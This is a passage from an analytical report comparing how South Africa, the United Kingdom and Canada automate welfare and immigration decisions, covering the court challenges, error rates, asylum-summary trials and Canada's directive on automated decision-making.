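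In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court decided a challenge to the grant's rules and described how they had tightened (Twala, 2025). At first people could apply electronically or by other available means. In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law into ordinary welfare law and accepted only online applications. It also lowered the income limit to R350 a month, though a later settlement raised it to R624.

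The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs two automated checks on applicants. It compares their details with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records. It also has banks check how much money came into each applicant's account that month. The state contracts commercial banks for this work, according to *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (May, 2026). If the two checks conflicted, the 2022 rules gave priority to the bank's answer.

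Both checks can go wrong. People who once paid into unemployment insurance may still be on that database long after losing their jobs. A research unit that studied the grant in 2021 reported that the unemployment data were more than a year old, and estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35%. The bank check counts money regardless of its purpose. *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights*, an allAfrica opinion piece (2026), gives the example of an unemployed person whose grant application fails because they had earlier collected donations for an aunt's funeral.

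Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The software did not cause all of the decline, since the income limit and other rules changed at the same time. By March 2023 approvals had recovered to 8.3 million, while the government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit.

### Why the High Court ruled against the state

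Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively through reasonable measures "within its available resources". Twala asked whether the rules were reasonable, rational and fair, rather than applying a four-step proportionality test. But South African case law also requires a government to explain why it chose a policy and what alternatives it considered, a burden the claimants had carried at The Hague.

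The National Treasury, which led the defence, said that any reasonable system needs safeguards against fraud and waste. Twala agreed, and accepted that the scale of the grant created a huge risk of abuse, but he still rejected the main safeguards.

| Feature | The state's defence | The judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Online-only applications | Fast and simple; people can borrow a smartphone from relatives or their chief | Excludes poor and rural people, while other grants allow applications in person |
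| Database checks | They show who has received money from public bodies | The state knows the data are out of date and cannot expect applicants to correct them |
| Bank checks | No other method proves income as reliably | They treat every deposit as income, whatever its purpose |
| Appeals without new evidence | The state conceded that the process was too narrow | Applicants must be able to submit new information |

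The Treasury argued most plainly from efficiency on the first point, saying that nobody could reasonably expect the state to refit its offices for a less efficient way of applying. Twala answered that speed did not help people who could not get online, and that the government was already testing an alternative.

The judge also found that the state used these barriers to cut the number of recipients and save money. Some evidence supports this finding, since the budget for the grant fell from R44 billion to R36 billion, then to R33.6 billion, and the state kept using databases it knew to be wrong. But he sometimes inferred the purpose from the effect, and the Treasury insisted that it only wanted to keep out people who did not qualify. The appeal judges could reject his finding about motive and still hold that the checks were unreasonable because they excluded so many eligible people.

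The state also warned that the grant could cost up to R60 billion more a year if gifts and one-off payments no longer counted as income. People would receive that money if the court's definition of income is right. Refusing to pay them is different from saving money by doing the same work with fewer officials, although both appear as lower spending in a ministry's budget.

### The appeal

Damons (2025) reported in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* that Twala himself allowed the state to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

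*Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the lawyer for SASSA and its ministry told the hearing that about 15 million people were on the system, and that replacing the automated process with human work would cause "administrative paralysis". The judges expressed doubts. Pieter Meyer asked why officials could not help people without a phone at SASSA's offices, and Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when the state introduced online applications. By then, a measure meant for closed offices had become the normal procedure, so the alternative looked like an extra expense. The state pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

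About 8.5 million of the 15 million people receive the grant. If an official spent ten minutes a month on each of the other 6.5 million, SASSA would need, by a rough calculation, nearly 6,800 full-time staff for this alone. That would be a serious expense, so the warning of paralysis has some basis, but few people have asked for officials to review all these cases. Twala ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, but the order does not require officials to decide them all. SASSA could also ask people by text message to explain a deposit before it refuses them, and pass only the disputed cases to an official.

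The Treasury's largest figure, R93 billion to R139 billion a year, was the cost of raising the grant and the income limit. Jason Brickhill replied for the two organisations that they wanted gradual increases. The R20 rise in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of spending on social grants.

The organisations also told the court that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that the state rejected 99% of appeals, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. The rejection rate is weak evidence that the original decisions were correct, because the rules that the High Court struck down barred applicants from submitting new evidence, so most appeals could only repeat the first result.

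Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. A planned permanent income support policy is delayed because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. The government has extended the "temporary" grant until March 2028, and people still apply online. SASSA was still checking their bank accounts every month when the appeal judges heard the case.

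### A design, a legal basis or automation itself

The Dutch court removed the system's legal basis because the law allowed the use of secret models and almost unlimited data without independent control. Parliament remained free to write a better law.

The South African ruling would have a greater effect if it survives. The two organisations had offered the judge a milder option on the bank checks, under which SASSA would report on how to repair them and ignore their results until the court was satisfied. Judge Twala instead declared the rules behind both the bank and database checks invalid. That would leave SASSA with the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire, which he upheld. The Treasury objects that without the bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone, including people who do not need it.

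Even so, his order does not require a person to decide each claim. Software could approve everyone whose answers meet the conditions, which is the fourth rung of the ladder of delegation. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley similarly argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that governments have to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

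The two governments also reacted differently to losing, and one reason may be that South Africa would find it harder to do without automation. Dutch fraud teams could manage without SyRI, since only 22 of their 160 projects between 2008 and 2014 had used it or its forerunners. South Africa has never had officials decide cases for this grant, so it would have to build a human process for millions of people, and the state made that difficulty a central part of its appeal. Money is another explanation, because the Dutch judgment did not require the state to pay anyone a larger benefit.

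## The United Kingdom: sorting visa and asylum cases

Britain's Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, withdrew a visa-sorting system in 2020 before any court hearing and so avoided a ruling. The Dutch and South African governments defended their systems in court and lost.

The ministry had introduced this "streaming tool" in 2015, when it was handling nearly three million applications a year to enter the country. It had also been moving visa work from 110 local centres to a few large ones, where fewer officers knew the applicants' countries first-hand.

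### How a colour set the time for each case

Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, described the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). Software worked through a series of yes/no questions about each application and rated it Green (low risk), Amber (medium) or Red (high). Istanbul also had a "Super Green" rating for cases that needed little or no judgement and could go to junior staff. The ministry said in its business plan that the tool would help cut costs and make decisions more secure.

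Officers still decided every application, but managers expected them to decide three times as many Green cases a day as Red ones. The table shows the figures for visit visas at the Croydon centre in early 2017, with the minutes based on a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

| Rating | Decisions expected per day | Minutes per decision | Applications in two months | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 96% |
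| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 81% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 49% |

Officers used the extra time on Amber and Red cases for checks such as verifying documents, telephoning employers and interviewing sponsors in Britain. Small changes could affect the ratings. When staff in Croydon temporarily deleted a single question, some applications moved from Green to Amber, which created more work.

The colour also affected which decisions managers checked. They had to review refusals of Green cases and grants of Red ones, but usually not decisions that matched the rating. Croydon had five managers to review more than 3,600 decisions that went against the rating in those two months. Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", because officers might look for evidence that fitted the colour and overlook the rest.

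### How often officers disagreed with the tool

Croydon's officers granted nearly half of the Red visit applications, so a Red rating did not amount to a refusal. For settlement visas, which let people live in Britain, they granted 72% of Red applications but 62.5% of Amber ones. Either the colours predicted little for settlement applications or the officers gave them little weight.

The Green figures are harder to interpret. Officers refused only 3.6% of these visit applications, which could mean that the tool had picked safe applicants or that six minutes was too short to find a problem. At a later inspection, Croydon staff said that 99.5% of Green applications were granted. The Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service, reported that the inspectors were confident that officers judged Red cases individually but less sure that they did so with Green ones.

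A random test could separate the two explanations. If officers gave randomly chosen Green applications the full checks used for Red cases, and refused no more of them than of other Green applications, the tool would have sorted them correctly. Germany's tax filters select 2% of returns at random for a similar reason.

### Nationality and past refusals

The tool used nationality as one of its factors, and according to BBC News, campaigners alleged that the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers acted for the charity that sued, said that applicants of those nationalities received higher risk scores, faced more scepticism from officers, waited longer and were refused far more often.

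Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) describes the campaigners' further objection that past refusals fed into later ratings. As a hypothetical example, suppose officers ought to refuse 10% of applicants from each of two countries. Applicants from the first country are rated Red, so officers spend 18 minutes on each case and catch nine in ten of those they should refuse. Applicants from the second are rated Green, so officers spend six minutes on each case and catch three in ten. The refusal rates are then 9% and 3%. If the tool treats refusals as evidence of risk, the first country looks three times as risky, although the whole difference comes from how long officers spend on each case.

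Bolt found that the Home Office updated the tool with feedback from officers and with records of known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. Those records are better evidence than refusals because they concern what people did after they arrived. But they can still be skewed if enforcement officers investigate some nationalities more than others.

### The withdrawal in 2020

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sued with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the charity argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers replied that the ministry would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and the ministry stopped using it on 7 August.

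No judge therefore examined the alleged list of nationalities or weighed the tool's savings against its harm. The withdrawal also left no precedent for the ministry's other tools. Australia's welfare department achieved a similar result during Robodebt when it chose not to appeal tribunal decisions it had lost.

The Home Office continued to sort applications but changed the criteria. Alam, writing in the newspaper Eastern Eye, reported that the department would sort the "overwhelming majority" of applications by personal attributes, such as previous travel, and ignore nationality. Ignoring nationality removes the most direct discrimination, but people from countries whose citizens seldom get visas will also have less travel to show.

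The ministry expected a redesigned system by that autumn. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, inspectors found the "interim" replacement still in use more than two years later, at centres that had handled over 1.29 million visit applications in nine months. *An inspection of visit visa operations*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, concluded that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law. On that evidence, the lawsuit improved the system but did not end triage.

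It did little to make such tools more open. Bolt had urged the ministry to explain the streaming tool to the public, and the ministry answered that "unscrupulous parties" could exploit the information. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration accepted this worry as reasonable. The Dutch state had made the same argument for keeping its fraud model secret.

### Choosing people for removal and couples for investigation

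Two other immigration tools were already running when the Home Office withdrew the streaming tool. One, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), picks out migrants and recommends a decision or enforcement action, as Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* explains. The campaign group needed a year of freedom-of-information requests to learn this.

Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the ministry had used IPIC since 2019–20 and that about 41,000 people were then facing removal action. The government says the tool makes the work more efficient by showing caseworkers what to do first. Critics fear that caseworkers will simply approve what it recommends. Settling this would require data on how often caseworkers reject a recommendation and how many of the recommendations they accept are wrong.

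Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, allowed the ministry to withhold some details of IPIC to protect immigration control. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. The regulator could ban their unlawful use, according to Computer Weekly.

The other tool looks for sham marriages, which couples enter only to get around immigration rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that the ministry had automated this work in 2015 and introduced a machine-learning model in April 2019. Developers trained the model on three years of marriage referrals. If those referrals over-represented some nationalities, the model would probably over-represent them too. This risk resembles the feedback loop in visas, but it was present from the start.

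The model sorts couples into "pass" and "fail", and those who fail face what the legal charity Public Law Project calls "invasive and unpleasant investigations". The ministry had noted possible indirect discrimination in its assessment, meaning that an apparently neutral rule disadvantages some groups. In 2023 a tribunal hearing a dispute over access to information agreed that there would be some indirect discrimination. Public Law Project then began a legal challenge to the tool itself.

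### Trials of AI summaries in asylum cases

The Home Office later trialled two language-model tools for asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers officers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country and policy on it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officers who had each tool with officers who did not, between May and December 2024.

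| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, so reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officers recorded their own times, and the ministry chose available offices rather than a representative sample.

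Specialists read every interview summary before the officers saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore measured how officers work with checked summaries, and could not show what happens when an officer relies on a bad one.

To see whether the tools affected decisions, reviewers scored a sample from each group. They rated similar shares satisfactory, and the ministry concluded that the summaries had not affected quality. But the evaluation does not give the sample size. If reviewers scored 50 decisions from each group and about half were satisfactory, a gap of ten percentage points or more would appear by chance about one time in three. A sample that small could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

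The trial was also too small to test fully whether the tools affected some groups of claimants differently from others. The ministry did not calculate whether the tools were worth their cost or follow the decisions through to appeal. None of the 11 officers interviewed about the summaries thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people often don't notice such influence.

Of the 26 officers who answered a survey, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the trial version simple, so officers who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it.

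### The tools in live use

All asylum officers have had the policy search tool since July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found after a six-month investigation that claimants do not learn that officers have used either tool. The digital rights group wants the ministry to suspend both.

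Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first check. A second check covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, equivalent to 15% of the original sample. If the ministry drew the 203 at random, the true failure rate at the first check is probably between 17% and 28%, well above the 9% in the trial.

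The two rates measure slightly different things. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it contains the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot make it fail. The trial, by contrast, removed summaries with missing information. The new standard is therefore more lenient about omissions, yet more summaries failed under it.

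Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, assuming about 70,000 cases in four months. The ministry has not published the number of cases, but even if it were a tenth of that, the specialists would have checked only about 3%. The ministry has stopped testing the policy search tool.

The inspectorate is considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The ministry says it monitors the tools regularly and has promised updated evaluations.

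### Whether officers still decide

The ministry requires officers to read all the evidence. It says that trained caseworkers make every asylum decision and that the tools only assist them. That claim is formally correct, since neither tool proposes to grant or refuse a claim for asylum. Both would count as information support on the ladder of delegation.

But a summary also selects which facts the officer sees. Suppose a woman mentions a second arrest on page 38 of her interview and the summary leaves it out. An officer who reads only the summary may refuse her because she seems to have been arrested only once, years ago. The officer has made the decision, but from facts selected by software. A legal opinion for Open Rights Group made the same point about both tools in March 2026, the Electronic Immigration Network reported. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* also objects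 that the country notes the policy search tool condenses are themselves summaries.

A requirement to read everything would solve the problem if officers followed it. Illingworth doubts that they can do so and still save 23 minutes, because the trial measured that saving in the time they spent on the transcript. A more innocent explanation is that officers read the transcript once in full and later use the summary to refresh their memory. The evaluation did not test which explanation is right, but the ministry could find out by recording which pages officers open.

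Officers have strong reasons to take the shortcut. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports an inspectorate survey in which 84% of asylum officers said that senior managers cared most about quantity, while 2% said quality. Only about a quarter regularly met their targets. Officers typically left after about 11 months, so many had little experience of what a summary might omit. Some had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, though neither was approved for this work.

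A summary contains no recommendation for officers to overrule, so it has no overrule rate. The closest equivalent would be how often officers find and correct an error. The inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven messages in four months. If close to 22% of summaries were faulty, officers either did not notice most of the faults or did not report them.

One remedy would be to show claimants the summary. They can already ask for corrections to the interview record, and they know best what is missing. In a proportionality test, showing them the summary would be a strong candidate for a less restrictive alternative, as would including references to the transcript. Review by claimants would, however, use up some of the time saved.

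### The queue and the human alternative

The government's case for faster decisions is strong. At the end of 2025, 64,426 people were waiting for an initial asylum decision, and 33,595 of them had waited more than six months, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. In early 2021 the average wait had reached 473 days. Someone who waited that long, was refused, and then spent nearly 50 weeks on an appeal, the 2025 average, would have waited more than two years in total.

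The standard of decisions under the human procedure was not high either. The inspectors found that only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were of satisfactory quality. In a separate exercise, the ministry's own specialists reviewed 47 grants of asylum and found too little evidence for the decision in 37. A good search tool could help inexperienced officers find the policy they need.

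Faster first decisions can also move the delay to the appeals stage. In 2023 the ministry reduced an old backlog by 82% from its level in June 2022. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* found that it had sacrificed routine quality checks to do so. New appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to over 29,000 the year after. More decisions lead to more appeals, but some refusals were also flawed. In 2024 the ministry reviewed some refusals before they reached a tribunal, and 74% of those it withdrew were wrong or partly flawed.

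The time the tools could save is small compared with the loss of staff. If each tool saved as much time as in the trials, together they would save an hour per case. Across the roughly 135,000 decisions of 2025, that equals the work of about 85 full-time officers, each working 1,600 hours a year. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 officers left. Persuading more of them to stay might save as much time and would keep people at the ministry who can recognise a bad summary.

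The official figures so far do not show the promised increase in speed. Open Rights Group calculates from them that monthly decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, while the time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing or in the mix of cases could also explain these results, so they do not prove that the tools slowed the work.

### Whether the withdrawal slowed other tools

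There is little sign that losing the streaming tool made the Home Office more reluctant to automate. It kept using IPIC and the marriage model, and began replacing the visa tool at once. Open Rights Group's *New report* describes AI in October 2026 as embedded across the immigration system. The asylum trials did not start for almost four years, mostly because capable language models became widely available only in late 2022.

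The lawsuit may have made the ministry more careful about nationality. The asylum evaluation compared outcomes for applicants of the most common nationality, and the visa tool's replacement mostly did not use nationality. But no one knows how many tools the ministry would have adopted if the charity had not sued.

The withdrawal counts against a strict ratchet, since the ministry gave up a five-year-old tool within days. It could do so with little extra work because it kept sorting applications. Giving every Croydon applicant the time allowed for a Red case would have taken about 946 working days over those two months in 2017 instead of 542, or 75% more.

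## Canada: automatic approval of visa applications

Canada also uses software to sort visa applications. The software can approve part of an application, whereas Britain's streaming tool affected only how long officers spent on a case. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began using it in 2018 under a rule, still in force, that its systems may approve but may not refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

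### How the software approves part of an application

An application to visit Canada has to pass two checks. Eligibility is about whether the person meets the conditions of the programme, and admissibility is mainly about security and criminal records. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* sets out the procedure:

1. The software sorts applications by complexity and sends the complex ones to an officer for a full review.
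2. It approves the eligibility of the routine ones.
3. An officer checks the admissibility of those routine applicants and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the software's finding on eligibility.

Routine files include applications from some people whom Canada approved to visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). Officers write some of the software's rules from experience, and machine learning produces others by finding patterns in past files that predict an officer's approval. Staff review these patterns as if-then rules before the system applies them, and the system cannot change them by itself. Staff can trace an approval to a particular rule, although the rule may reflect officers' past habits rather than anything in the law. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent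 fraud.

Most of these systems only partly reach automatic approval, the fourth rung on the ladder of delegation, because an officer still makes the final decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software can grant some applications outright: electronic travel authorisations and a temporary emergency scheme for Ukrainians. In both, the software uses only rules written by officers.

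### From two countries to every country

In 2017, senior managers approved using machine learning to generate rules because visa applications were rising. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) found that little was known about how the department decided to automate. The later steps are better documented. The table draws mainly on IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

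| Start | Applications covered | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Visitor visas from China and India | Growing volumes, better service |
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners already in Canada | Using officers' time where it is most needed |
| January 2022 | Visitor visas from all other countries | Growing volumes, new efficiencies |
| October 2022 | Visitor records, for visitors already in Canada | Easier sharing of work between officers |
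| Late 2023 | Work permits under a youth exchange programme | Simpler eligibility checks |
| May 2024 | Spouses and partners abroad | Reuniting families sooner |

The department has also automated some eligibility checks for work permit extensions and for the sponsors of refugees. By early 2026, its systems had assessed more than 7 million applications, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. That total includes applications that the software passed to officers, so it is not a count of automatic approvals.

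The best-known figure for time saved comes from the visitor visa models. *IRCC Officers Using Advanced Data Analytics to sort and process TRVs*, the immigration consultancy MyConsultant's summary of the 2022 announcement, reports that the models sorted routine files 87% faster than officers alone. The figure covers only routine files and does not show whether other applicants got decisions sooner.

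The earlier systems made the later ones easier to justify. IRCC modelled the 2021 project for spouses on the visa systems, and by 2022 it had four years of experience with China and India to cite. Learning from earlier systems in this way is reasonable and does not by itself make expansion irreversible. The software came to cover more types of application, but it did not start refusing applications.

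### Chinook speeds up refusals

People often confuse these models with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC first piloted in 2018. Chinook takes applicants' details from the department's case system and displays them in a spreadsheet so officers can work through many files quickly. It also helps officers prepare reasons for their decisions, including refusals. IRCC says Chinook contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions.

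The rule against automatic refusals therefore still allows software that makes refusals quicker to write. Critics suspected that Chinook also made refusals more common. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported from court documents that study permit refusals rose from 31% in 2016 to 33% in 2017 and 34% in 2018, but most of that rise came before Chinook. *Chinook*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports refusal rates above 80% in 2020 for students from several French-speaking African countries. The government responded that rates have always varied from year to year. Neither set of figures separates Chinook's effect from changes in the applicants or in policy.

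### What applicants had to prove in court

The leading Federal Court decisions concern Chinook rather than the approval models. This is unsurprising, because successful applicants have no reason to sue and an officer signs every refusal.

In one of the first cases, a student named Ocran learned only after challenging the refusal of her application that an officer had used Chinook on it. The minister defended the tool by pointing to the high number of applications, according to Best Lawyers' *In "Chinook" immigration system, profiling is encouraged*. The court record did not include the spreadsheets because the department had not kept them. The court dismissed her case on other grounds and did not decide whether the record was deficient, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*.

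In 2023 a work permit applicant named Haghshenas challenged the use of the Chinook software. According to Fasken's *Federal Court affirms the assistance of artificial intelligence* (2023), he argued that using Chinook was unfair, and that no decision made with it could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI did not determine whether a decision was reasonable.

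Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, compare this case with four later ones. An applicant named Raja lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. Three other applicants won by attacking the reasons:

- In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The court did not object to stock phrases as such, but found the reasons illogical.
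- In *Khosravi*, the officer had hardly responded to a detailed study plan. The judge mentioned Chinook but did not find that it had caused the error.
- In *Mehrara*, the officer doubted that a study plan made sense for the applicant's career, without dealing with her evidence about her education, work and business plans.

An applicant who blames the software must connect it to a specific error in her own case, such as evidence that the officer ignored. She can also win without knowing anything about the software if she shows that the reasons for the decision do not answer her evidence. Judges prefer this second argument because Canadian courts review whether such decisions are justified, transparent and intelligible, which they naturally assess by reading the reasons. In *Singh*, by contrast, the refugee claimants challenged the procedure itself.

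This approach helps people whose refusals are badly explained, but it seldom reveals why an officer gave bad reasons. Suppose Chinook leaves half of a study plan off the screen. A court can set aside one refusal that ignores the plan, but officers would keep using the same screen for thousands of other students. To prove that the screen caused the error, a student would need to know what the officer saw, and the department may have deleted it. In *Mehrara*, the court did not need the deleted material to decide the case, but it warned that routinely deleting such material might not be best practice, especially where it included risk indicators.

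### The directive on automated decisions

The main safeguard before a system starts is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The directive took effect in 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and older ones they change significantly. The electronic travel authorisation system, one of the few that can grant a whole application, was built earlier and so has not needed an impact assessment.

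A department first completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about the system's risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce them. The score determines which of four levels applies to the system. The safeguards in the table come from the directive's 2023 version.

| Level | Expected impact | Share of risk points | Final decision | Approval to operate |
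|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None required |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | None required |
| III | High, hard to reverse | 51–75% | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | 76–100% | A person | Treasury Board |

Departments must also test systems for bias, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. Outside experts must review any system at Level II or above.

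The boundary between Levels II and III is the most important one for human control, because a person must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. A department can affect which level its system falls into. If its measures to reduce risk earn at least 80% of the available points, it may deduct 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum and falls into Level III. The deduction reduces this to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. Rewarding careful design makes sense, but human review may still be needed for cases where that design fails.

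The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has amended the directive several times. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments report on their compliance, test systems for effects on human rights, and record how often officials override the systems. It also proposed limiting unacceptable uses and ending the duty to publish source code. The government published the amended directive in June 2025, according to Macdonald's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (2025).

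Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even systems that only present an officer with information from several sources. Chinook may fit this description, though it dates from before 2020. IRCC lists an impact assessment as "in progress" for a tool that puts application information into one spreadsheet.

Canadian directives are internal rules without the force of law, and breaking one leads to administrative rather than judicial sanctions (Mabkhout, 2026, *Directive*). An applicant generally cannot win in court merely by showing that a department ignored the directive.

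### The 2026 strategy

Canada's immigration department published its first AI strategy in February 2026 (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026, *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*). The strategy repeats the rule that tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. It also rules out the use of "black box" models, whose logic people cannot follow, in decisions on applications. The department says it does not want fully autonomous AI.

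Within these limits, IRCC wants to use AI to help assess eligibility, recommend options to officers and check whether documents are complete and valid. It is testing a tool that looks for forged documents, and a similar tool could flag odd travel patterns or inconsistent information for an officer to investigate. Since 2023 it has also used machine learning to find patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud, which help it choose new applications for extra verification. Officers who decide applications do not see the results of this analysis directly, to guard against refusing applicants just because a system flagged them.

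The strategy lists sorting applications and writing summaries among low-risk administrative tasks that are not part of decision-making. But the government's guide applies the directive to software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-made criteria, and to summaries that help officers determine eligibility. The guide is more convincing, because both tasks affect what an officer looks at and for how long. In its February 2026 briefing, IRCC said it did not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications, which would for now rule out a tool like Britain's for asylum summaries.

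Budget pressure may push IRCC to automate more. The federal AI strategy for 2025–27 encourages departments to "think AI" when they plan and ask for funding. Moving2Canada (2026) reported that IRCC's staff fell 20%, from 13,910 in September 2023 to 11,148 in October 2025, while more than a million applications remained in the backlog. The department says the cuts bring spending back towards its pre-pandemic level and have nothing to do with AI tools.

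### Whether approving only is a stable place to stop

The argument for automating only approvals is that a mistaken approval does not harm the applicant. The state bears the risk, and an officer usually still checks for criminal and security problems. People with routine files get an answer sooner, and officers have more time for other files. IRCC also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, and expects them to approve most of the visitor record applications that its software sends to them.

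Critics can reply that approving some people automatically changes how officers see the rest. For example, if officers should refuse 200 of 1,000 applications and the software correctly approves the eligibility of 500, the other 500 contain all 200 bad applications. Officers who used to find problems in 20% of cases now find them in 40%. If this makes them more suspicious and they wrongly refuse an extra 5% of the 300 good applicants, 15 more people are denied visas, even though the software refused nobody.

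The label on those files could strengthen the effect. IRCC calls them "complex", but *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, written by an immigration lawyer for Meurrens on Immigration, describes the early pilot for applications from China as sorting them by risk and sending the medium- and high-risk ones to officers. An officer would read a "complex" file carefully but would expect to find a problem in a "high-risk" one. Favouring people who have visited before also helps those from countries whose citizens Canada has tended to admit.

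Whether the remaining applicants wait longer depends on what the department does with the time it saves. Suppose it has 1,000 files, each needing a ten-minute review, and automatic findings of eligibility reduce this to four minutes for the 500 routine files. The department saves 3,000 of its 10,000 minutes, enough to spend six more minutes on each of the other files. If it also cuts its staff by 20%, it loses 2,000 minutes and has only two more for each of those files. A cut of more than 30% would leave the non-routine applicants worse off than before automation.

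To address this kind of harm, the Treasury Board Secretariat proposed in 2024 that the impact assessment include a question on whether *not* being subject to a tool would hurt anyone. IRCC could answer it by publishing refusal rates and waiting times, by country, for applications that its software does not approve, and comparing them with those for similar applications from before 2018. It could also mix some routine files, unmarked, into officers' ordinary work, so that officers keep seeing straightforward applications and cannot assume that every file they receive is one the software did not approve.

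The rule against automatic refusals has lasted eight years, through several extensions and a large cut in staff. This is good evidence that automatic approvals need not lead to automatic refusals. But the rule is only departmental policy. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act already allows automated systems to make decisions, and the directive lets software decide alone at Levels I and II, whether the decision is an approval or a refusal. A future minister could therefore abandon the rule without asking Parliament for new powers.

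The Federal Court's rulings make that less attractive, because a refusal has to address the applicant's evidence and stock phrases are often not enough. A department under pressure can more easily keep the rule and use software to approve the easy cases, flag the doubtful ones and help draft the reasons, while an officer spends a few minutes on each refusal and signs it.

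## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten projects from the countries covered so far. "In law" means a statute permits that rung of the ladder of delegation, whether or not any office has reached it in practice.

| Project | First step | Efficiency justification | Highest rung | Legal test applied | What stopped or reversed it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
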